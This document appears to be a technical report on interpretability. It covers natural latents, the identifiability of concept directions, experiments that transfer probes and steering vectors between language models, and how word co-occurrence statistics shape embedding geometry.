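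A looser definition of redundancy requires only that once we have seen either X₁ or X₂, the other adds no information about the hidden variable. A variable that meets this condition and mediation is called a stochastic natural latent, since it can include some randomness of its own. In *Redux*, Lorell (2026) proved that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one whose total error is at most 1,771 times as large. An earlier proof, with a constant of 9, was wrong. Lorell used language models to write the new proof in a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. Contributors soon reduced the constant to 96, but even then a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only a deterministic one with an error below about one bit. The best possible constant may be close to 2, which would make the result much more useful.

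### A shared language and two topics

An example invented for this report shows that naturality and identifiability don't always occur together. Two passages are in the same language, which is Italian or English with equal probability. Each passage is about sport or politics with equal probability, and the two topics match 90% of the time. The topics are independent of the language. X₁ is the language and topic of the first passage, X₂ is the language and topic of the second, and we ignore everything else about the passages.

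| Hidden variable | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1.53 | 0 |
| Language | 0.53 | 0 |
| Language and the first passage's topic | 0 | 0.47 |

Language is perfectly redundant, since either passage reveals it, but it doesn't mediate, because a reader who knows that both passages are in Italian can still guess the second topic from the first with 90% accuracy. A 10% chance of a wrong guess leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the first topic gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the second. Adding the first passage's topic to the hidden variable removes this mediation error but creates a redundancy error, because the second passage leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the first one's topic.

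No exact natural latent exists here. Every combination of topics is possible, so the passages are certain to agree only on language, which isn't enough. More complex summaries of the topics don't help much either. In a comment under *Redux*, written at a reader's request, Claude Opus 5 analysed a similar pair of noisy bits that usually match. Any non-constant deterministic summary of such a pair has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, summed over the two bits.

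Half of the guarantee still holds for language. Because language is redundant, it is a function of every variable that mediates between the passages. So if Bob's variable fully explains the connection between them, it must determine the language, though Alice can't reconstruct the rest of Bob's variable from language alone. Being able to recover language from Bob's variable may be the more important half for someone who wants to find a familiar concept inside an unfamiliar mind.

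Now suppose a model reads some text and predicts the next word from a vocabulary of four: "vote" and "goal" in English, "voto" and "gol" in Italian. If the context gives separate evidence about language and topic, and leaves a little doubt about each, the probability of each word is the probability of its language times the probability of its topic. This is the upright four-token model again. The first coordinate of the embedding is the log-odds of Italian, and the second is the log-odds of sport. The step from "vote" to "voto" equals the step from "goal" to "gol". If the contexts vary enough to satisfy the diversity condition, these steps are parallel in every distribution-equivalent model. So language has an identifiable direction even though it is not a natural latent over the two passages.

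Topic also has an identifiable direction, for the same reason, although unlike language it isn't even redundant. The theorems about identical predictions don't distinguish between the two.

Naturality doesn't imply an identifiable direction either. Suppose two office memos have nothing in common except their author, whose name appears at the top of each. The name is an exact natural latent, because it can be read from either memo and nothing else connects them. But halfway through a sentence about parking spaces, the next word may not depend on the author. If it doesn't, and the diversity condition holds, the last-layer embedding can't vary with the name at that point.

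Both theories assume equal predictions, but identifiability fixes a model's vectors up to a linear map, whatever they represent, while naturality is a property of a variable over chosen parts of the world and doesn't depend on how a model encodes it. The theories overlap at the embedding. A language model's next-token probabilities depend on the context only through the embedding, so the embedding mediates between the context and the next token. By the central theorem, it must determine anything that can be inferred from each of them alone. Most words are enough to identify their language, so there is good reason to expect the embedding to encode language, though not necessarily along a line.

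### Theories that begin with hidden concepts

In the model of text that *I Predict Therefore I Am* assumes, a list c of discrete concepts, such as topic and sentiment, generates both the context x and the next token y:

p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c), summing over every combination c of concept values.

This builds in mediation, because the context and the next token are independent given the concepts. Written as a formula, the paper's main result is

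f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c | x)] + b,

where the square brackets hold one log-probability for each combination of concept values, A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. If this holds, and the context leaves little doubt about the concepts, the paper derives the familiar phenomena from it. Changing one concept moves the embedding along a fixed direction, adding that direction steers the model, and a linear probe can read the concept off.

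The matrix generally isn't invertible. With 27 yes-or-no concepts there are about 134 million combinations, but the embedding has only a few thousand entries, so it would have to lose most of the detail in the log-probabilities.

The result assumes that the model predicts the true distribution and that its unembeddings satisfy their half of the diversity condition. It also assumes that the context and next token together leave almost no doubt about the concepts. For the tokens used in the proof, learning the token without its context must barely change the probabilities of the concepts. A further "coverage" condition requires that swapping one of these tokens for another in a given context also barely changes these probabilities.

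Does this show that the concepts exist? On its own, the assumption that hidden concepts generate text rules nothing out. Any distribution over contexts and tokens has the required form if we let c be the context itself, which is the same lazy choice that Bob had. So the extra conditions have to do the work, and they are hard to satisfy together in any interesting way. For two tokens y₁ and y₀, Bayes' rule gives

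log [ p(c | x, y₁) / p(c | x, y₀) ] = log [ p(y₁ | c) / p(y₀ | c) ] − log [ p(y₁ | x) / p(y₀ | x) ].

The coverage condition keeps the left side small for every c, and the approximation becomes exact only as the left side shrinks to zero. The two terms on the right must then be almost equal. Since one depends only on the concepts and the other only on the context, both must be nearly constant. The odds between the two tokens therefore hardly change from one context to another, and under the diversity condition the embedding hardly changes either. The paper suggests that the coverage condition need only hold for the concept values relevant to the context, which would be weaker, but the proof applies it across the whole sum.

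The formula can also hold equally well for concepts that people wouldn't name. For example, we could replace "topic" with a contrived concept that is the topic if the text is in English and the opposite topic if it is in Italian. Together with language, this concept produces the same combinations in a different order, so the formula still holds. In the four-word example, the ordinary topic has a consistent direction because the evidence about it adds to the evidence about language. The theorem doesn't explain why the text has this additive property.

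The experiments in *I Predict Therefore I Am* begin with synthetic data, where the hidden concepts are known. A small network learned to predict a missing variable from the others. With more observed variables, linear classifiers identified the concepts from the network's internal vectors more accurately, as the theory predicts. This is decent evidence that a predictor recovers hidden causes if the data has them.

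The paper acknowledges that it can't check the theorem directly in real language models, because nobody has a list of the true hidden concepts. Instead, the researchers used 27 concepts that Kiho Park and others had compiled in 2023, each with a set of word pairs such as "accept" and "accepts" or "Austria" and "Vienna". For each concept, they computed the difference between the vectors of paired words and separately trained a linear classifier to tell the first words in the pairs from the second. In models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 families, each classifier aligned much more closely with its own concept's difference vector than with the others. The result held when they used separate halves of the word pairs for the two calculations, and disappeared when they shuffled the labels.

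The directions generalise across words, but a linear classifier that separates two clouds of points tends to point from one cloud to the other, whether or not a hidden concept produced them. The choice of concepts also limits what the test can show about the world. Sixteen of the 27 concern English grammar or word-building, such as plurals and the prefix "un-", another is capitalisation, and four are translations between European languages. Only a handful, such as a country and its capital or a thing and its colour, concern what the words stand for. The researchers later added eight pairs on subjects such as truth and toxicity and got similar results, though the data were noisier.

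In an appendix, the researchers try to check the theorem's assumptions. They trained 27 probes, scaled the outputs to sum to 1, and used the result as a stand-in for the probabilities of the hidden concepts. The theorem requires the most likely possibility to have a probability close to 1, but in 95% of cases it was below about 0.25. The paper reports that the estimated error term is still small, but this is partly because the formula multiplies by |log ε|, which shrinks as the doubt ε grows. The formula was derived for ε close to zero, so the check offers little support. The stand-in is also odd because it divides a total probability of 1 among 27 concepts, several of which could apply at once.

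Another appendix, "LLMs Mimic the Human World Model, Not the World Itself", bears directly on the objection from human convention. It argues that models learn the compressed picture of the world that people put into words. On this view, even if the theorem succeeded completely, it would show only that models converge on human concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis would still need a reason why learners without access to human writing would arrive at the same concepts.

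In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) assume instead that all concepts are binary and that each token reveals the values of all of them. The context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open, so it could be "king" or "queen". They prove that if the odds of a concept stay the same across all contexts that leave it open, the steps between tokens that differ only in that concept are parallel, at least within the part of the space those contexts span. The odds do stay the same when the concepts are independent.

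More surprisingly, linear directions also appeared in simulations where Jiang and colleagues generated the relationships between concepts at random. They trace this to gradient descent, the standard training method. When a context rules out a value of a concept, the model has to push some probabilities towards zero, and for that task gradient descent settles on one particular direction. They prove this for simplified versions of the training problem. If concepts with random relationships also get linear directions, then a linear direction is poor evidence that a concept is natural. It still suggests that the model has learned some variable from its data, which is a weaker but useful conclusion.

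### When Alice and Bob only nearly agree

*Natural Latents* allows mediation and redundancy to hold approximately, but it still requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, which real models never do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), an earlier post from the same research programme, shows by counterexample that nearly equal predictions need not give nearly equal natural latents.

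Suppose a million-bit message X₁ enters a channel and X₂ comes out. Alice is almost certain that the channel works and X₂ is a copy of X₁. Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and X₂ is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. For Alice, the whole message is a natural latent, with errors of around a billionth of a bit. For Bob, X₁ and X₂ have nothing in common, so his natural latent is empty. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, but their natural latents differ by a million bits.

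Commenters objected that this is how it should be. Alice and Bob believe they live in very different worlds, and a short message, such as the result of one decisive experiment, can rightly overturn someone's whole picture of a subject. The objection seems right about Alice and Bob, but it also means that a KL divergence of 50 bits doesn't guarantee shared concepts. Language models can easily be that far apart, since a gap of 0.05 bits per token adds up to 50 bits over a thousand tokens. Identifiability has a similar weakness, since two models with a small KL divergence can still have very different representations.

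The post also offers a partial fix, in which Alice and Bob each construct a natural latent by resampling instead of taking any natural latent. They draw a fresh X₁ from its distribution given X₂, and a fresh X₂ from its distribution given X₁. Their latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the message. A later addition proves a general bound of this kind, though the bound gets worse as the number of observed variables grows, and the post calls it mediocre.

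According to *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, if a variable stays approximately natural over a mixture of data distributions as the proportions change, then it is approximately natural over each distribution in the mixture. For a language model trained on a blend of web pages, books and code, this suggests a sensible requirement that a concept remain natural when the blend changes. A rival theory called Condensation also aims to describe when two agents will use the same hidden variables. Condensation supplies criteria for choosing among models with hidden variables, and agents who apply them can expect to share some of their concepts. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) compares the two theories mathematically.

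### Testing a direction for naturality

The stochastic version suggests a practical test. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the post with the faulty proof (∃ means "there exists"), points out that one can search a dataset for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Any of the three is then a stochastic natural latent over the other two. The flaw in the proof doesn't affect this search.

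One could test a language direction in a trained model similarly. To test redundancy, one could fit a linear probe for language, apply it separately to two passages from the same document, and check how often the two readings agree. To test mediation, one could measure how well the model predicts the second passage after reading the first, then replace the first with an unrelated passage in the same language and measure again. If language mediates between the passages, the model should predict the second passage equally well in both cases.

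With real documents, the first passage would almost certainly help a lot in predicting the second even when the language is known, because it also reveals the subject, the names and the style. As in the invented example, language would pass the redundancy test and fail the mediation test, but it would fail by much more than 0.53 bits. At best, language would be one component of a natural latent.

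A researcher could get a better result by tossing a coin to pick the Italian or the English shelf of a library, then drawing two passages from that shelf at random and independently. Language would then mediate perfectly, because this sampling method ensures that the passages have nothing else in common. The same direction in the same model can therefore pass or fail depending on how someone divides the text. To use a pass as evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, one would also have to argue that the division reflects structure in the world rather than the researcher's choice.

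## Experiments that carry directions from one language model to another

No two separately trained language models make identical predictions, so it takes experiments to find out whether they share concept directions. The usual method is to run the same texts through two models, fit a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's, and measure how much the map preserves.

Roeder and colleagues tried this alongside their proof. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of the entries in one model's vectors that vary together with weighted sums of the entries in the other's. The score is 1 if a linear map turns one set of vectors into the other, and 0 if the two sets are uncorrelated. The first task was artificial and designed to meet the theorem's assumptions. Two networks with different random starting weights learned to sort points into 18 classes, and the score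 between their two-dimensional representations reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. In another task, where networks learned to match the top and bottom patches of small photographs, the score grew with training time, the amount of data and the width of the network.

For GPT-2, they ran about 2,000 sentences through the four published sizes and compared the models at the last layer and three earlier ones. They kept only the 16 to 768 directions in which each model's vectors varied most, because noise in the other directions can produce spurious correlations. As mentioned earlier, the last layers agreed best. The method chose its weighted sums using the same sentences it scored them on, which inflates the scores. But it had the same freedom to fit the data at every layer, so the difference between layers is probably real.

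### When a good fit means nothing

Suppose we compare two models on just two texts, and each model represents each text as a two-dimensional vector. Unless the first model's two vectors lie on one line through the origin, some matrix maps them exactly to any two vectors we choose, including random ones. The same happens in higher dimensions whenever a model's vectors have at least as many entries as there are texts. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, cite a result by Simon Kornblith and others that a similarity measure unaffected by any invertible linear transformation generally can't distinguish between any two models in such cases.

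Using more texts reduces overfitting but doesn't eliminate it. With 4,096 entries and 12,800 texts, ordinary least squares would account for about 32% of the variance in pure noise (4,096 divided by 12,800), but none of the variance on new texts. A fitted map is therefore evidence only if it works on data not used to fit it and does much better than a map fitted to the same vectors with their pairings shuffled.

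Even then, a map could score well by matching the length or subject of a text without preserving the concept of interest. So researchers also carry a concept direction through the map and check whether it still works in the second model.

### From small models to large ones

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, ran ten million tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, through two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. They fitted an affine map (a matrix plus a constant offset) from layer 20 of the small model to layer 20 of the large one. To make a steering vector in the small model, they took its average activation over prompts that showed some behaviour and subtracted the average over prompts that didn't. They then used the map to convert this vector into one for the large model.

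They tested the result on 13 sets of two-choice questions, on topics such as narcissism and deontological ethics. For each question, they measured how strongly the large model preferred one answer, once with a carried steering vector and once with a vector made in the large model itself. The average correlation between the two measurements ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 across the question sets. In a separate test, a carried direction for refusing requests had much the same effect as a native one.

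The correlations are less impressive than they look, because some correlation would appear even if the carried vector did nothing. Without steering, the model already answers some questions more confidently than others, and at low steering strengths both versions stay close to those answers. Steering with a random vector would have shown how much correlation to expect, but the paper reports no such baseline for this test. The paper's formula also adds the map's offset to the steering vector, although the offset should cancel when we subtract one average from another.

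Other work within one family suggests that a difference in size is not a great obstacle to carrying directions between models. *VERS* (2026) carried a direction for reducing expressions of doubt from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters into larger Qwen3 models, and the direction shortened their output at every size up to 235 billion. The full vectors carried over much less well, as a tool trained on the small model rebuilt only 33 to 39% of the variance in two larger models' vectors, compared with 63% in the small model's own. A single direction can evidently still work when the map between models loses most of the other information in the vectors. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) restricted the map to a rotation, and its carried steering vectors scored an average of 5.6 points lower than native ones on a measure of faithfulness.

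### Features that nobody chose

Sparse autoencoders reduce the worry that researchers find the same concept in two models only because they looked for it, since nobody names the concepts beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. These directions are called features, and many correspond to recognisable subjects.

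In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired the features of two models by checking which ones were active on the same tokens. They compared how the paired directions were arranged in each model. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the canonical correlation score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A score based on the distances between features was only 0.195, though random pairings scored almost zero. This pattern resembles the upright and slanted toy models, which a linear map connects even though their angles and lengths differ.

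Features on related subjects also tended to match as a group. In two small Pythia models, the emotion features scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. The country features in two Gemma models scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, a difference that could be due to chance.

These figures cover only the pairs of features that remained after filtering, typically about 20%. Lan and colleagues dropped features that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose strongest tokens had nothing in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. Random pairings scored low, so the selection alone did not create the agreement, but most of each autoencoder's features have no counterpart in this comparison. Lan and colleagues accept that a notable fraction of features are idiosyncratic.

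Bello and colleagues also compared autoencoders for the two Gemma-2 models. Without their steering tests, I would discount the result almost entirely.

Researchers put the 16,384 feature directions from each model's autoencoder in a matrix and fitted a linear map from the larger model's matrix to the smaller one's. The total error was about 114, far below the error for random matrices of the same shape. But the calculation assumes that feature 500, for example, represents the same thing in both autoencoders, and nothing in separate training makes the numbering match. If every feature direction has length 1, as is usual, a map with 3,584 inputs should also leave an error of about √(16,384 − 3,584) ≈ 113 when the features are unrelated. The random matrices may have given a larger error only because their entries were larger.

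### Which differences count

Lan and colleagues' two scores disagree because each ignores different changes to the vectors. Yao and colleagues argue that this problem runs through the whole field. On their account, the "linear representation hypothesis", the idea that models represent concepts linearly, is a family of claims, and a researcher has to state which transformations leave a representation the same. They compare three sets of transformations:

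| Changes that count as harmless | What must still match |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus a shift | Parallel steps, dimensions of subspaces, canonical correlations |
| Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling and a shift | All of the above, plus angles and nearest neighbours |
| Rotation, reflection and a shift | All of the above, plus lengths, distances and steering strengths |

The more changes we call harmless, the easier it is for two models to count as the same. The theorems about identical predictions establish only the sameness in the top row, which almost any two models would have if we compared them on few texts. Models of different widths could hardly meet the standard in the bottom row. The version of canonical correlation that both Roeder's and Lan's teams used doesn't quite fit the top row, because it first discards the directions with little variance, and an invertible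 matrix can change which directions those are.

Yao and colleagues also point out that probes and steering vectors transform differently. Suppose both are (1, 1), and we rewrite the model so that the first entry of every activation is ten times larger. The steering vector is a displacement, so it becomes (10, 1). The probe has to give the same reading as before, so it becomes (0.1, 1). The two vectors, which were identical, are now about 79 degrees apart. "The truth direction" of a model is therefore ambiguous unless we specify whether it is for reading or for steering.

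### Between model families

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, took this difference into account when comparing Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, which come from three companies. They fitted maps in both directions between each pair of models, using 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts and a layer a little under halfway through each model. They carried a steering vector from model A to model B by multiplying it by the map from A to B. To carry a probe from A to B, they in effect converted B's activations into A's and applied A's probe to the result.

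The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, and the maps were built without labels for either. In all twelve combinations of concept and ordered model pair, a carried probe kept 81 to 91% of the native probe's above-chance performance. For example, if a native probe ranked a true answer above a false one 97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, a carried probe that kept 85% of that advantage would do so about 90% of the time. Carried steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of the native effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in eleven of the twelve combinations.

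Sadeghi and Becker set thresholds in advance for calling a direction shared, and nine of the twelve combinations were inconclusive by those thresholds. The maps also lost information, accounting for 48 to 70% of the variance on new neutral texts but only 13 to 47% on the texts about the two concepts. The probes still worked, which suggests that these concepts are among the better-shared parts of the vectors. Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps rather than from a difference between the models.

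Murphy and Brostow (2026) set a harder test in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* by allowing only a rotation to map one model's directions onto another's. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency, averaged over many contexts, to produce that word then or later. They fitted the rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no stem with them. They did this for 56 ordered pairs of models, drawn from 17 models in five families.

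Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow compared the side effects of the carried direction with those of the receiving model's own direction across about 2,500 words. When a rotation carried the direction, the rank correlation was 0.78 around the middle of the models and 0.72 near the end. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78 at the same places, and rotations fitted to shuffled words scored about zero. A rotation cannot stretch or slant the space, so it has less freedom to succeed by chance. The theorems about identical predictions don't explain why a rotation comes so close to the best linear map.

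Part of the agreement comes from the unembeddings alone. Trained models scored 0.78 in late layers on a 0-to-1 scale of how similarly two models arrange words. When the researchers replaced the layers with random ones but kept the trained unembeddings, the score was still 0.57. Removing what co-occurrence statistics could account for lowered the trained score only to 0.72, which counts somewhat against the objection that the agreement just reflects text statistics. These directions are for single words, so the scores don't establish that models share a direction for a concept such as tense.

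### Translation without paired examples

All of these maps require knowing which vector in one model corresponds to which in the other. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the paper Blee-Goldman asked Wentworth about, presents a method that doesn't need these matches. It works on text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector, usually for search. Given vectors from two such models for different texts, the method learns a common space and translates vectors from one model to the other. The translated vectors had high cosine similarity with the second model's own vectors for the same texts, across models with different designs, sizes and training datasets. Jha and colleagues warn that someone who stole a database of vectors could use the method to extract sensitive information about the underlying documents.

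An algorithm without paired examples can use only the shape of each cloud of points, so it can succeed only if the two clouds share detailed structure. This makes the result less likely to be the product of a flexible fit. It is less direct evidence about concept directions, because a successful translation between two spaces need not be linear. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations for the same task. Developers also typically train text-embedding models to give similar passages nearby vectors, so some of the shared shape results from that training.

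### Many vectors with the same effect

Even if a carried vector steers the second model successfully, the map may not have found that model's own direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a steering vector cannot be uniquely identified from a model's behaviour. For a small change v to an activation, the change in the logits is approximately Jv, where J is a matrix. If another vector u satisfies Ju = 0, then J(v + cu) = Jv for any number c, so v + cu steers the model just as v does. The comma coordinate in the earlier toy model is such a u. However, J varies with the context, so a vector that has no effect in one sentence may have an effect in another.

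They tested this in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, with five traits such as formality and sentiment. They added random vectors at right angles to each steering vector and used classifiers to rate the output. The ratings differed by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. An ICLR 2026 abstract of the work, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, reports that the altered vectors kept 95–100% of the original effect.

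However, the added vectors also changed the model's output substantially. For formality in Qwen, the steering vector moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and an added vector of the same length moved them by a further 40.9, but in ways that a formality classifier doesn't detect. The ratings may also be insensitive to steering. Two sentiment vectors for Llama pointed more than 120 degrees apart and still received similar ratings. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as striking evidence of equivalence, but it could equally mean that the test barely detected the steering.

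So the experiments support a weaker conclusion than the proof does, namely that many vectors can change one trait by about the same amount. This doesn't contradict the theorems about identical predictions, because at the last layer the diversity condition rules out directions that leave the probabilities unchanged, and a vector's full effect on the probabilities determines the vector.

Transfer experiments usually judge a steering vector by its effect on one trait, but a vector can have that effect without closely matching the receiving model's own vector for the trait. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found that some emotion vectors carried over from another model steered selectively even though their cosine similarity with the receiving model's own vectors was only 0.18 to 0.29. Random vectors with thousands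 of entries would rarely be that similar, but the carried and native vectors were still more than 70 degrees apart.

According to the ICLR abstract, uniqueness can return under assumptions of statistical independence, sparsity (only a few factors are active at once), validation in several environments, or consistency across layers. The fuller paper did not test whether imposing independence, sparsity or invariance restores uniqueness. In its trials with new topics and genres, most differences between the original and altered vectors remained small, so varying the prompts alone does not seem to be enough.

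Agreement across several models might narrow the choice further, since a vector that is idle in one model may not correspond to an idle vector in another. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) offers a method that could help. The method averages a direction over several source models and reconstructs it in a new model without examples of the behaviour.

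### Overlapping training text

Most of the models in these comparisons learned from overlapping text. The four GPT-2 models shared a training set, as did the two Pythia models. The makers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma all draw heavily on the public web. The researchers also fitted their maps on Wikipedia or the Pile, the kind of text all of these models have seen.

Bello and colleagues limit their hypothesis to models with the same tokenizer and the same training data. They suggest that such models learn the same structure from the data, including syntax, meaning and which words occur together. If so, directions should transfer between these models whether or not the directions reflect anything beyond the text. Sadeghi and Becker's transfers between model families make it less likely that the agreement depends on one company's design, but their three models are all transformers, and nobody controlled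 their training data.

Jha and colleagues compared models trained on different datasets. But datasets with different names can contain many of the same web pages, and even datasets with no pages in common could both consist of people writing about the same subjects in the same language.

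## Analyses of the text that models learn from

One objection to treating concept directions as natural abstractions is that they may only reflect how often words appear near each other. Researchers have investigated this by searching models' training text, and in some cases have derived a model's geometry from these counts alone.

### How often a fact has to appear

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations such as the one between a country and its capital. For some relations, the same matrix and offset approximately convert the model's middle-layer vector for any subject ("France") into the final vector from which it predicts the object ("Paris"). The researchers estimated the matrix and offset for each relation from eight examples. They analyzed 24 of their 25 relations, excluding one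 because 74% of its answers were Antarctica.

To score a map, they used it to edit the vector for one subject so that the model should give another subject's answer, for example, that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of edits that work is the map's causality score. They then counted how often subjects and objects appeared together in the training text of three models, the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. OLMo's developers publish its training data.

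The average number of times a relation's subject-object pairs appeared together had a correlation of 0.82 with the relation's causality score, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for the objects alone. Scores averaged above 0.9 once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. The researchers tested the OLMo models at eight points in training, and this held whether a relation passed the threshold early or late.

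A model can apparently store a rare fact without a linear map for it. Given five examples, OLMo-7B could name a star's constellation 84% of the time, but the causality score for that relation was only 44%. Its pairs appeared together about 21 times on average. Frequency therefore seems to affect how a model stores facts as well as whether it learns them. This rests on very few relations, though, and the study observed the counts without varying them. Relations that people write about often may also be simpler in other ways.

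The dependence is regular enough that a model's linear maps can be used to estimate how often a term appears in its training text. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model to make this estimate for OLMo and then applied it to GPT-J. The estimate for an object was within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% when they used only the language model's accuracy and confidence. When they trained on GPT-J and applied the result to OLMo, the figure fell to 49%. Individual estimates could be far off: the true count for "Princess Diana" was 27,094, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

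Whether a model learns a linear map for a relation depends partly on how much people write about that relation, which is a poor guide to how natural a concept is. To explain why the map for capital cities sends France to Paris, or why a concept has the particular direction it has, we need to know which words appear together, because frequency doesn't explain these facts.

### From independent attributes to parallelograms

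Two older methods, word2vec and GloVe, give each word a single vector based only on co-occurrence statistics. The important quantity for a pair of words i and j is the log-ratio

log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ],

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words near each other and P(i) and P(j) are their overall probabilities. The log-ratio is zero if the words meet as often as chance would predict, and positive if they meet more often. These methods in effect choose short vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors is close to their log-ratio.

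*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and that each attribute independently multiplies the word's chances of appearing near other words. For example, suppose that two words of the same gender appear together 1.5 times as often as they otherwise would, and two words of different genders half as often. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so their other attributes cancel out. The log-ratio with any masculine word is higher for "king" than for "queen" by log(1.5/0.5), about 1.1, and with any feminine word it is lower by the same amount. The same holds for "man" and "woman". Both pairs therefore have the same difference with every word in the vocabulary, so the step from "queen" to "king" equals the step from "woman" to "man", and the four vectors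 form a parallelogram.

The logarithm turns independent multiplications into sums, which is one reason why text might have the additive property that the earlier example with "vote" and "voto" depended on. On Wikipedia text, log-ratios did better than raw ratios on a standard test of 19,544 analogies, including pairs of adjectives and superlatives.

A 2020 study by Hsiao-Yu Chiang and others found that analogies survive when the sentences that mention both members of a pair are deleted, which suggests that these directions don't come only from those sentences. Korchinski and colleagues found the same when they set the relevant entries to zero in a table of Wikipedia counts. Their theory explains this result. With 12 attributes there are 4,096 possible words, so the deletion removes only one of the 4,096 entries in each word's row, and "king" still appears with many other masculine words.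 The analogies also survived when the researchers added noise to the theoretical counts and discarded 85% of the words.

### Twelve months on a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to concepts that vary continuously in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They found that in English Wikipedia, how often two months appear together depends almost entirely on the interval between them. Relative to chance, April and June appear together about as often as September and November. This regularity is enough to arrange the representations of the months in a circle.

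Take some invented numbers. Let the log-ratio of a month with itself be 0.6, and let it fall by 0.1 for each month of separation, reaching 0 for months half a year apart. January's row in the table is then

0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5.

February's row is the same list shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front, and each later month's row shifts it one place further. This pattern makes the matrix circulant. Word-embedding methods take their coordinates from the matrix's eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that the matrix only rescales when it multiplies them. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue, and the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues matter most.

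1. Number the months from 0 for January to 11 for December, and give month m the value cos(30m°). This is a wave with one cycle per year.
2. Multiply this list by the matrix. The new value for month m is the sum of all twelve old values, each weighted by that month's log-ratio with m.
3. The month g places before m and the month g places after it have the same weight. Their values add up to cos(30(m − g)°) + cos(30(m + g)°), which equals 2 cos(30g°) cos(30m°).
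4. Every pair therefore contributes a multiple of cos(30m°), and the multiple doesn't depend on m. In total, the old value is multiplied by 0.6 + 2(0.5 cos 30° + 0.4 cos 60° + 0.3 cos 90° + 0.2 cos 120° + 0.1 cos 150°) = 1.49. The month half a year away adds nothing, because its weight is 0.
5. The same argument works for sin(30m°), with the same eigenvalue. The two waves give each month a pair of coordinates, which after scaling are 0.5 cos(30m°) and 0.5 sin(30m°).

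January is then at (0.5, 0), April at (0, 0.5), July at (−0.5, 0) and October at (0, −0.5), with the other months in calendar order between them. A constant list is also an eigenvector, but it doesn't separate the months because it adds the same number to each. Waves with several cycles per year have eigenvalues of 0.2 or less. The circle accounts for 83% of the variation between the months.

The constant adds 0.3 to every dot product, and the circle adds 0.25 times the cosine of the angle between the two months. For January and February the total is 0.52, close to the 0.5 in the original table.

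Dependence on the interval is enough to produce waves. The exact values determine which wave is strongest. In Wikipedia, the log-ratio falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows, and the slowest wave is again the strongest. Karkada and colleagues found the circle in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of Gemma-2-2B. "May" was out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, but it was in the right place in Gemma when the prompt made clear that it meant the month.

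### Why a probe can read latitude and longitude

The mathematics is similar for historical years, although they don't wrap round. If the co-occurrence of two years depends on the interval between them, the strongest pattern in their vectors is a slow wave that rises from one end of the timeline to the other. It looks like half a cycle of a sine wave, from trough to peak, bent at the ends but nearly straight in the middle. A probe that uses only this wave can account for 98.6% of the variance in the position of evenly spaced years, and it can add a little of the faster waves to straighten out the rest.

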